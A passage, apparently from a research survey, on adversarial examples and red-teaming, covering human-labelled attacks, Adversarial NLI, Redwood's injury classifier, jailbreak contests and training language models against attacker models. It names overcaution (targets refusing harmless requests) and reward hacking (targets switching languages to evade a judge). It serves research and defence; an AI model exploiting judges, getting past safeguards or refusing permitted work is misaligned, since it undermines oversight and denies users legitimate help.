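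Only one worker labelled each digit, but the differences are much too large for careless answers to explain. The attack's lack of a fixed limit is a more important qualification. The attack continued until the network was as confident in the wrong class as it had been in the right one, which required larger changes on the more robust networks. For the convolutional network, the average perturbation was 21% of the digit's overall size with no defence and 59% with the critic. A limit would have stopped many of these attacks before the digit changed. The 19% for adversarial training is therefore not the share of wrong labels that such training would produce.

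The critic gave the greatest robustness of the methods tested, but the convolutional network's error on ordinary digits rose from 0.64% to 0.93%. The critic saves some human labour because nobody has to decide in advance how large a change can be before the label becomes wrong. People still had to label the original digits, and confirming that the altered ones had changed took 10,000 human judgements.

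### Altered text

Copied labels are less reliable for text than for images because text has no equivalent of a tiny change in colour. An attack has to replace whole words or letters, and one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Many attacks delete a word and use a language model to fill the blank. In "the film was ___", "dreadful" fits as well as "wonderful", so these attacks need a separate filter to keep out opposites.

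Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to five standard language tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same. Some methods used sentences or templates written by people, or added harmless distractions such as a random web address, and the researchers accepted these examples as valid. Eight methods rewrote text automatically. Five crowd workers labelled each example from these methods that passed two automatic filters, and the researchers kept an example if at least four workers gave it its original label.

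Only about 10% of the automatic examples survived, and Wang and colleagues conclude that most attacks tend to produce invalid or ambiguous text. However, automatic filters removed most of the other 90% before crowd workers saw them, either because they fooled one model but not two others or because they changed too many words. Among the examples from word-replacing attacks that reached the workers, between 29% and 47% survived, depending on the task. Workers failed to agree on a label for roughly a third to a half, and agreed on a new label for about 18% to 31%.

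Even those figures overstate the damage, because some ordinary sentences would fail the same test. On unaltered examples, the average worker was right between 80% and 89% of the time. If five such workers answered independently, at least four would be right on only 75% to 91% of ordinary sentences. The altered sentences still met that standard much less often.

TextBugger, which mainly introduces typing errors such as "fo0lish", lost far fewer examples at the human stage than attacks that substitute other words. In the film reviews, 78% of its examples that reached that stage passed. Readers can still recognise a misspelled word, so copying the original label is safer.

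A later study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), measured the baseline directly. The researchers asked 378 people to read film and service reviews of up to 50 words, some of them altered by one of nine word-replacing attacks. Nobody in this part of the study saw two versions of the same review. People gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the unaltered ones.

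According to the paper, people would put 28% of the altered reviews in a different class. But people also disagreed with the recorded label for 11% of unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the 28%.

This average combines very different results for different attacks. With BAE and CLARE, two attacks that use a language model to fill in blanks, people gave the original label only 55.4% of the time, barely better than chance. With four others, including TextFooler, the figure was between 84% and 88%, not significantly different from that for unaltered text. A developer who uses one of those four can copy the original labels for short reviews with little loss of accuracy. Results might differ for longer texts or tasks that depend on finer distinctions.

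Limiting the number of changed words, the natural equivalent of the limit for pictures, did not help preserve the label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no relation between the share of words changed and whether people still gave the original label. More changes did make a review harder to understand and more likely to seem computer-altered. Overall, people suspected that 60% of the altered reviews had been changed by a computer, compared with 21% of the originals. Such suspicion matters for a spammer who has to convince a reader, but a clumsy sentence with the right label can still be useful for training.

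TextFooler did well in this study and badly in Adversarial GLUE, where only 37% of its film-review examples passed human review. The rule requiring four of five people to agree explains part of the difference. Another likely cause is that Wang and colleagues kept only examples that fooled several models. Several models may change their answer because the meaning of the text has changed, so selecting the most effective attacks may also select invalid ones.

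If a third of the sentences in a test have wrong labels, a model that reads them correctly is marked wrong, and the test understates its robustness. Wang and colleagues collected five human judgements on each sentence and removed the mislabelled ones. Models still did poorly on the remaining examples. ELECTRA, a language model that averaged 93% on the ordinary tasks, fell to 42%.

### Examples with no original

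A generative model can also make adversarial examples from scratch. These have no original label to copy, so the only candidate label is the class that somebody asked the model to generate.

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), Song and colleagues used a class-conditional GAN, which makes a picture G(z, y) from random numbers z and a requested class y. *AT-GAN* (2019), a later paper on the same problem, sets out the search they used. It starts from random numbers z⁰ and looks for nearby numbers z that minimize

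λ₁ · mean of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log C(y | G(z, y)) − max over y′ ≠ y of log f(y′ | G(z, y))

The first term penalises moving any of the random numbers by more than ε. The second is small when C, an extra classifier, still assigns the picture to the requested class. The third is small when f, the classifier under attack, confidently assigns the picture to some other class. The λs set the weights. If the search succeeds, the two classifiers disagree about the picture, and the attacker assumes C is right.

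C stands in for the labelling oracle, but nothing guarantees that its labels are correct. *AT-GAN* points out that a picture that satisfies C may not look like anything to a person, so the method needs human evaluation. Although the program generates the pictures automatically, Song and colleagues had crowd workers label every adversarial example, and they counted an attack as successful only if the workers' label differed from the classifier's. They first tested the labelling procedure on ordinary MNIST digits.

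A better generator can make the requested class very reliable. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) used StyleGAN and altered the inputs that control either a picture's overall style or its fine random detail. Three crowd workers labelled each of 4,800 adversarial pictures from ten scene classes and two object classes. The majority vote matched the intended label for 99.2% of the pictures, with 99.7% for changes to fine detail and 98.7% for changes to style, which were coarser and left a few pictures unrecognisable.

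This is some of the best evidence that people need not check every example. At that rate, about 38 of the 4,800 labels would be wrong, probably fewer than in many hand-labelled collections. The task was fairly easy, though. Workers chose from a short list of broad categories and could still recognise a strange-looking room as a room, whereas Zhu and Bento's labellers couldn't identify most of the generated cats and dogs. A developer could check a few hundred examples for each new generator and set of classes, then rely on the intended labels if nearly all of those checked are right.

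### Training with labels from people

If altered examples have changed class, one remedy is to have people relabel them and train on the new labels. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* tested this with the 500 digits that Tramèr and colleagues' program had altered and ten people had labelled. The researchers trained one set of networks with the human labels and another with the original digits' labels.

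They began with two versions of the same network, one trained normally and one adversarially trained against PGD, and continued training each on the altered digits. In a final experiment, they trained on PGD examples and human-labelled altered digits at the same time. The last column of the table shows how often the network agreed with people on 100 of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand.

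| Starting network | Further training | Unaltered digits | Under PGD | Hand-altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | Copied labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary | Human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarially trained | None | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarially trained | Copied labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarially trained | Human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
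| Ordinary | Human labels and PGD examples together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Copied labels severely harmed performance. The ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell below the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests that many of the copied labels were wrong, although the researchers do not report how many. Human labels prevented most of the harm but brought little improvement. The adversarially trained network's agreement with people rose by nine points, while its accuracy under PGD fell by 37. The researchers concluded that human labels were the better choice, but they did not recommend training in two separate stages with either kind.

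Training on both kinds of example together worked better. The jointly trained network scored 13 points higher on the hand-altered digits than the network adversarially trained only against PGD, but 10 points lower under PGD. Its results varied during training and at one point reached 87% under PGD and 76% on the hand-altered digits, though choosing the best point by its test results makes any method seem better than it is. The researchers did not try joint training with copied labels, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the human labels and how much from training on everything at once. Each of the two attack tests used only 100 digits.

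Having ten people label 500 digits is a modest amount of work, and developers can reuse the labels for many networks because the program alters the digits without reference to any particular one. PGD, by contrast, makes new examples before every update, much too quickly for anyone to label them. People can set a cautious limit in advance and check a sample afterwards, but the training itself has to use copied labels.

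## What do human adversaries add to machine-made attacks?

People can write new inputs that make a model fail, whereas most attacking programs alter existing inputs in a few fixed ways. Training on human-written attacks makes a model harder to fool with others of the same kind, but the evidence that it improves the model on other data is much weaker. Collecting these attacks is also slow, because other people have to check that each failure is real.

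### A writer, a model and a second opinion

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) collected training data this way for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a short passage and then a sentence, and decides whether the passage makes the sentence definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each round had four steps.

1. A crowd worker receives a passage and one of the three labels, and writes a sentence that fits the label but might fool the model.
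2. The model classifies the sentence, and the worker sees the probability it gave to each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
3. If the model's answer differs from the assigned label, two other people label the sentence. If they disagree, a third person breaks the tie. The researchers discard sentences that remain in dispute.
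4. The researchers add the round's sentences to the training data, train a new model and start the next round against it.

In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby pitch during a match and the crowd chants its name. A worker who had been assigned the label "definitely correct" wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The model labelled the statement "neither", but both checkers agreed with the worker.

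The first round used BERT, a language model trained on ordinary inference data. Later rounds used several copies of a stronger model, RoBERTa, that were also trained on data from the earlier rounds. The program picked a copy at random for each attempt so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single one.

| Round | Training sentences | Model disagreed with the writer | Other people confirmed the error | Average time per confirmed error |
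|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,946 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.3 minutes |
| 2 | 45,460 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 5.9 minutes |
| 3 | 100,459 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 4.7 minutes |

The third round added passages from news, fiction and court transcripts, which probably explains the slight rise in errors. On Wikipedia passages, the only kind used in the earlier rounds, the confirmed error rate fell to 6.9%.

Having other people check the errors matters because, as a model improves, a disagreement between it and the writer is more likely to be the writer's mistake. Confirmed errors fell by more than half after the first round, but unconfirmed ones fell only from about 11% of sentences to 9%, so the checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors in the later rounds.

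Unconfirmed errors were also much less useful for training than confirmed ones when Nie and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of each. In the later rounds, a model trained on unconfirmed errors did no better than guessing. Even so, the full training set included many sentences that nobody had checked, mostly ones that the model had classified as the writer intended. Only the test sets consisted entirely of confirmed errors. A linguistics expert reviewed 500 of these errors from each round and found 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable.

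RoBERTa trained only on ordinary inference data was right on 31.1% of the combined test set, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. Adding the new adversarial sentences and one further data set to its training raised this to 53.7%, while its accuracy on one of the standard tests stayed at 92.6%. The improvement didn't depend on having more data. When the researchers replaced part of the ordinary training data with the same number of adversarial sentences, accuracy rose from 48% to 73% on first-round sentences and from 31% to 41% on third-round ones.

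People also found kinds of failure that a word-swapping program would be unlikely to find. In the third round, 63% of the reviewed errors depended on outside knowledge or additional facts, up from 53% in the first. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, argue that automatic methods tend to vary one aspect of a text, such as its grammar, while human writers are limited only by their creativity.

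Some of the failures were specific to the model that people had attacked. RoBERTa did worse than BERT and XLNet on the second- and third-round sentences, even though it was the strongest of the three on many ordinary tests. A collection of human attacks therefore partly reflects the weaknesses of the particular model attacked.

### Dynabench

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into *Dynabench*, an open-source web platform where volunteers, experts and paid workers try to fool current models. It began with four tasks: natural language inference, answering questions about a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. A later framework, *Dynatask* (2022), lets people create new tasks on the platform.

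The main measure is the validated error rate, the share of examples on which other people confirmed that the model was wrong. In 2021 it was between 33% and 35% for three of the tasks and 44% for hate speech. The tasks used different models and instructions, so these rates don't show which task is hardest. Rates reported for the same data aren't always comparable either. Nearly all of the inference examples seem to come from *Adversarial NLI*, for which Nie and colleagues reported a confirmed error rate of 9.5%. *Dynabench* reported 33%, presumably because the two groups counted attempts differently.

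Kiela and colleagues also studied how to get better attacks from people. For the positive-or-negative task, workers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied language than those who started with a blank page. For hate speech, the researchers hired analysts and gave them training and feedback, because recognising hate often depends on context that a casual worker may miss. For about half of the entries after the first round, the analysts also wrote a second version with a small edit that reversed the correct label. After four rounds, the model was right on 94% of HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests.

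Data written by human adversaries costs more. Kiela and colleagues estimated that writing and checking one *Adversarial NLI* example cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two earlier inference data sets. They expected the cost to rise as models improved, since more attempts would fail, and predicted that expert linguists would become essential. They acknowledged that the procedure suits tasks with a definite right answer, and that extending it to free text would need more research.

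### Does training on human attacks help elsewhere?

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) recruited 984 crowd workers, of whom 741 wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages and marked the answers in the text. The researchers randomly assigned each writer to try to fool BERT, try to fool ELECTRA, or work without a model. Writers earned $0.75 for five questions, and those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

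The researchers then built training sets of equal size from the same passages. For example, if two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, one set included those two. Another included two chosen at random from all the questions workers had written to fool BERT, successful or not. A third included two questions from workers who had written them without interacting with a model.

The table shows RoBERTa's results after training on each set of about 11,300 questions. The figures are the percentage of its answers that exactly matched the recorded ones.

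| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP (also written against a model) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on attackers' questions helped models answer questions from other attackers but usually made them worse at answering other questions. With BERT, Kaushik and colleagues got significantly better results from training on ordinary questions than on attackers' questions on nine of twelve outside data sets, by more than ten points on six of them.

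Attempts chosen at random usually made better training data than successful attacks alone. One likely reason is that successful attacks include more mistakes. If a question's recorded answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly will usually be counted as fooled, and the researchers had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions.

The bonus also changed what people asked about. In the development set for BERT, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 questions that fooled the model. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus learned to ask about something else. A model trained only on successful attacks gets little practice with a very common kind of question.

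Wallace and colleagues suspected that a single round was too few. They returned to natural language inference, with two labels instead of three, and ran 20 rounds on ten passages from old books. In each round, three separate groups wrote 550 sentences each: one with no model, one with a model that never changed, and one with a model that the researchers retrained after every round. At least three other workers labelled each sentence without seeing the writer's label, and the researchers discarded sentences on which there was no clear agreement. They kept about 63% of the sentences written against the retrained model, compared with 70% of those written with no model.

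Eight researchers wrote the 979 test sentences about the same ten passages, without using a model. For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences was the most accurate. Its accuracy then levelled off, while models trained on adversarial sentences kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on sentences written against the retrained model was right 84.4% of the time and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. People averaged 93.2%. Each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still considered the adversarial sentences better value in the long run.

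They attribute the gain to variety. Sentences written against the retrained model had a wider vocabulary and more complex grammar, and resembled one another less. Their labels were also harder to guess without the passage. A model that saw only the sentence guessed 75.4% of the labels correctly for ordinary data and 69.7% for data written against the retrained model.

The two studies differ in more than the number of rounds. Wallace and colleagues had people check every sentence and tested on the passages used in training, whereas Kaushik and colleagues checked only a sample and tested on other people's data sets. On two outside data sets, Wallace's models from all three conditions did about as well as the starting model, which had not been trained on the new sentences. So neither study found a general benefit on outside data, but Kaushik's team did find a loss. The training data may explain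 the difference. Wallace's models had already been trained on large ordinary inference data sets. Kaushik's did worst when they were trained on adversarial questions alone, and adding ordinary questions narrowed the gap on several data sets.

The hate-speech model's 94% on HateCheck suggests that some benefits carry over, at least to other difficult tests of the same task. Developers are safest using human attacks to supplement ordinary training data, collecting them over several rounds and checking each one. A developer who wants better performance on ordinary inputs and can afford only a few thousand examples would probably do better to buy ordinary ones.

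### Searching for rare failures

Average accuracy matters less when a single failure could be very harmful. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, tested whether people could find and remove nearly all of a model's failures on one narrow task (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). Redwood's follow-up post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), describes the original aim as a system that, as far as the researchers could tell, never produced an injurious completion.

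A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a classifier rejected proposals in which somebody got hurt. An injury counted if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut and was either new or worse than the earlier text suggested. Illness and death counted too. People could easily judge whether a proposal met this definition, but no program could supply the right answer.

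More than 100 people labelled proposed sentences as "yes", "no" or "unsure", although 25 of them did over 95% of the work. Labellers first had to match the staff's answers on ten examples. The researchers treated "unsure" as "yes" when training the classifier, because they preferred a false alarm to a missed injury. Only one person labelled each example in most of the training data. For the final test, two people labelled each example and a third settled disagreements.

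After training a first classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples, the researchers attacked it in three ways, retraining as they went:

- Contractors wrote examples by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would miss.
- GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased these examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted as harmless.
- Contractors rewrote further examples with a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

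People then labelled all of these examples. They found an injury in 46% of the handwritten training examples, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites. These rates are not directly comparable, because the classifier changed between rounds and some of the paraphrases started from examples without an injury. The paraphrases contained about 2,600 examples labelled injurious, compared with about 690 among the handwritten ones, but people had to read roughly five paraphrases to find each injurious one. The program saved writing time but added labelling work, and it could only vary attacks that people had already thought of.

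To measure progress, Ziegler and colleagues timed how long contractors took to find a new failure. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After all three kinds of attack | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors took to find a failure, with or without the tool, and the tool cut that time by between a third and two-fifths. Contractors also said the work was much more frustrating without it. The remaining failures seemed milder, since their injuries were more often implied than described, but only one researcher judged this, using ten examples for each classifier.

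On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. In a test of about 100,000 examples, each classifier, including the one never trained on attacks, missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries. They missed so few mostly because the threshold was very strict. The classifiers rejected anything with even a 0.2% score for injury, which meant discarding about a quarter of the harmless sentences. Human raters found the stories that passed the filter about as good as unfiltered ones. A threshold that strict might reduce quality much more in other tasks, and the researchers did not claim that the result would generalise.

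The researchers also didn't claim to have eliminated failures. Contractors could still find one in under half an hour, and the researchers used the same tool to find more blatant injuries than the contractors had. The 26-minute figure describes one group of people using one tool, so it doesn't establish how long a more skilled or motivated attacker would need.

The attacks were also harder for people to label. The two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary test examples but 10.2% of adversarial ones, because many of the successful attacks were borderline cases. Some of the classifier's apparent misses were therefore cases that people also found hard to agree on.

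Ziegler and colleagues also tried to replace the contractors with a language model, but this did not work well. They had no reliable automatic way to tell when the classifier had missed an injury, because a model that could do this could itself be used as the classifier. They instead rewarded the attacker model for writing sentences on which two classifiers gave very different answers. The researchers were looking for missed injuries, but often the classifier that was wrong had raised a false alarm about a harmless sentence. The attacker model also kept producing similar sentences.

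### Public contests and outside experts

Much of the human effort to attack chatbots and other systems built on language models now takes place in red-teaming contests. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has run a public contest called Arena since September 2024. Contestants win money by jailbreaking a model, which means getting it to break its rules.

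Gray Swan relaunched Arena on 20 October 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. The opening contest has $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It tests whether AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing the web for a user, can be taken over by instructions hidden in the material they read.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that contestants in 2024 jailbroke models from every company. Some open-source models failed within minutes. The most resistant took many hours, but clever contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. The best contestant in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson said developers have since made their models substantially more robust, and that attacking an agent takes much more technical skill than tricking a chatbot.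 He now sees fewer people who are both able and willing to do the work. Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep people interested.

This fits the earlier studies, in which people usually took longer to find each confirmed failure as models improved. However, it is one executive's account, and his company earns money from this kind of testing. The task also changed between 2024 and 2026, so the greater difficulty reflects the complexity of agents as well as the strength of the models' defences.

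Developers are also trying to widen the range of people who test their systems. In July 2026 Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes it as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts to identify new risks. Regional experts could be especially useful for judging failures, since someone who doesn't know a region's language or politics may not notice that an answer is harmful.

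A contest can show that someone is able to break a model, which is useful to know even if thousands of others failed, but it can't show that the work needed a person. To test that, researchers would have to give people and attacker models the same target, goals and budget, and have the same judges confirm every failure without knowing its source. They would also have to count different kinds of failure separately. Otherwise, a program that found one weakness and reworded the same attack a thousand times would appear to beat a person who had found ten weaknesses.

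## How are language models trained against machine attackers, and what do people still supply?

A language model can train against a second model that writes attacks, while a third model decides which attacks worked. People don't have to write the attacks or read the replies during training, but they still decide what counts as harmful, choose or describe the harmless requests the model must keep answering, and do some of the final testing.

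### One round of training

Redwood Research had no reliable automatic way to tell when its injury classifier had failed. The methods in this section use a judge model to detect failures. A typical round has five steps.

1. The program picks a request. It is usually a harmful one that the target, the model under attack, should refuse.
2. The attacker model rewrites the request in a way that might get the target to comply.
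3. The target replies. In some versions, the attacker then reads the reply and tries again.
4. The judge model scores the reply against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.
5. The program updates the attacker to make successful prompts more likely, and updates the target to make safe and useful replies more likely.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained both models this way at Microsoft, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. Their main rewards are simple:

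- For a harmful request, the attacker's reward is A and the target's reward is 1 − A.
- For a harmless request, the target's reward is H.

A measures, from 0 to 1, how fully the reply carries out the harmful request. H measures how relevant and detailed the reply to a harmless request is. The attacker earns a separate reward for coherent prompts that stick to the assigned request.

Without H, the target could get a perfect score by refusing everything. If half the requests are harmless, refusing everything scores about 0.5 on average, while refusing only the harmful requests can score close to 1.

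The program learns from differences between rewards. It runs several attempts at the same request and calculates for each one

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose four attempts have A scores of 0.8, 0, 0 and 0. The target's rewards are 0.2, 1, 1 and 1, so its advantage is about −1.7 for the first reply and +0.6 for each of the others. Training makes the first reply less likely. The attacker's advantages have the opposite signs, so the prompt that worked becomes more likely.

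If every attack fails completely, all the advantages are zero and the target learns nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an untrained attacker was too weak to prevent this, so they first trained the attacker alone, then alternated between the two models, updating each for ten steps at a time. On one test, the average success rate of attacks against the target was 21.8% with this initial training and 32.1% without it, although the three runs without it varied widely.

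### How this resembles GAN training

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their two models to the generator and discriminator of a GAN. In both cases, one score links the two models, and a change that helps one hurts the other. The program also updates them in turn.

This training differs from GAN training mainly in how outputs are labelled. In GAN training, a picture's label depends only on whether it is real or generated, but a reply's origin doesn't show whether the reply is harmful. The judge decides this using a rubric that the researchers fixed before training, and the attacker has no collection of real data to match. A target that does as well as possible has therefore only met the judge's standard.

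The judge also stays the same while the other two models change. They may learn to exploit it, as Ye and colleagues' student did with a frozen discriminator, so Bullwinkel and colleagues added rules by hand to limit the risk. The target's reward drops to zero if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin, because switching languages was an easy way to evade the judge. Another rule removes the attacker's reward for a well-written prompt if the prompt contains headings, numbered lists or code, which usually meant that the attacker was answering the harmful request instead of writing an attack.

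### From one trained model to two

The idea of training one language model to attack another goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker was also Gopher, with different instructions. A much smaller version of Gopher classified the replies as offensive or not. It was trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a data set from earlier human red teaming, so its classifications relied partly on human work.

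The target did not change during these attacks. Google DeepMind (2022) suggested several ways to use the failures afterwards, including blocking phrases that often appeared in harmful replies, removing offensive training data that the target had quoted, and training the target to make harmful replies less likely.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained attack and defence together in a single model, using a method called Self-RedTeam. WildGuard, an existing safety classifier, predicts whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender earns points for a harmless reply, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite score on each count, plus a bonus for keeping the intent of the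 original request.

Half of the 26,000 original requests were harmless, to discourage the model from refusing everything. Liu and colleagues show that LLM-LAT, another safety-training method, blocked nearly all harmful replies from a Llama model, but the share of harmless test requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Liu and colleagues also proved that if neither role can improve its score by changing its own behaviour, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe according to the judge. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero, and it counts any reply that scores zero or more as safe. Because the defender can always refuse, its best reply never scores below zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach the exact point where neither role can improve.

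Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use separate models for the attacker and defender because, they argue, a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They also object to giving the attacker a point whenever the defender loses one, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker wins on a harmful request only if the defender complies, and on a harmless request only if the defender avoids answering. The attacker therefore has to make one kind of request look like the other. Their judge picks the better of two replies, since language models tend to be better at this than at scoring a single reply.

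### What the training achieved

The table gives results for one target, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Columns two to five show attack success rates on standard collections of attacks, so lower is better. The last two columns show how often the target answered harmless requests that look suspicious, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Bullwinkel and colleagues call their method AdvGRPO.

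| Target | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless, WildJailbreak | Harmless, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measured by Paulus and colleagues* | | | | | | |
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% | 100.0% | 82.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| *Measured by Bullwinkel and colleagues* | | | | | | |
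| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

The two groups got quite different results for the same model before training, so it is safer to compare each method with its own starting point. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their targets answer more of the harmless XSTest requests than the earlier ones, but they took the earlier figures from Paulus and colleagues, whose untrained model already scored 13 points lower. No method changed the model's XSTest score by more than two points from its starting point.

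The 14-billion-parameter attacker produced a safer target than the 7-billion-parameter one, but that target also refused more of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. Paulus and colleagues saw a much larger drop in answers with a Llama model, which answered 98.8% of those requests before AdvGame training and 69.9% afterwards. Including harmless requests in training prevents blanket refusal, but the developers still have to measure how many of them the model no longer answers.

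Training the attacker alongside the target seems to help, though less than some other design choices. When Paulus and colleagues kept the attacker from improving, the success rate of attacks on the target rose from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak rate rose to 30.8% when they had the judge score each reply separately, and to 49.5% when they generated training text with the latest version of each model instead of a running average of recent versions.

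AdvGame's defence was also stronger against readable attacks than against strings of nonsense characters. Two automatic methods that write ordinary sentences succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time, compared with 25.3% for GCG, which searches for nonsense strings that work as attacks. AdvGame's own attacker writes ordinary language, so the target model is not trained against such strings.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

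An attacker can keep winning with one kind of attack, which teaches the target little about the others. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort attacks into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against an unchanging target used the same tactic 86.3% of the time. With Self-RedTeam, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, presumably because the target learned to resist each one and the attacker had to switch to another.

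Bullwinkel and colleagues used joint training, but their attacker still settled on a narrow set of approaches. They tried two existing remedies that encourage more varied word choice, but neither produced a real variety of strategies. They suspect this lack of variety is why their targets remained weak against DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that internet users wrote.

*DACE* (2026) proposes rewarding the attacker for using neglected parts of a list of strategies. It also keeps an archive of past attacks and trains the target on a mixture of new and old ones, choosing old attacks partly by how dangerous they still seem. This is meant to stop the target from forgetting how to resist attacks that the attacker no longer uses. The list limits what counts as new, so an attacker could cover all of it without finding a kind of attack that the list's designers left out.

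*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) extends joint training to AI agents. Its judge evaluates the whole sequence of actions and gives separate verdicts on whether the agent acted safely and whether it completed the user's task. An agent that refuses to do anything would fail on task completion.

### Goals in plain language

Many attacker models learn from a content-safety classifier, which may recognise abusive language but miss other problems, such as computer code that leaks private data. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained at NVIDIA that takes its goal as a plain description, such as getting a model to write malware. The researchers took the goals from garak, an open-source tool for testing language models.

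A large language model first expanded each description into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a rubric for judging the replies. The researchers combined the examples and disguises into 36,220 training prompts. The attacker, a small model, Qwen3-8B, received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 if the program could not extract an attack from its output. A judge model used the matching rubric to decide which attacks had succeeded.

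Training raised the attack success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the goals used in training, and from 20.87% to 29.35% on new goals. The attacker learned something that carries over to new goals, but the gain there was much smaller. The two pairs of figures come from different tests. For the training goals, the model that had written the rubrics also judged the replies. For the new goals, the researchers used garak's own detectors, which mostly search for fixed patterns in the text and can miss a harmful reply that takes an unexpected form.

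On some new goals, the success rate was zero both before and after training, because the large model had changed the goal while expanding it, so the attacker's goal no longer matched what the detector checked for. Padmakumar and colleagues recommend checking the goal descriptions carefully. They would also have preferred to have people evaluate the replies, but for many of the new goals this takes specialist knowledge. They did not train a target against these attacks, so it is unknown whether the wider range of goals would produce a better defence.

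### Rules from people, examples from models

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has used another approach to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Instead of retraining the chatbot, it adds classifiers that read the conversation and can stop a reply. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the procedure:

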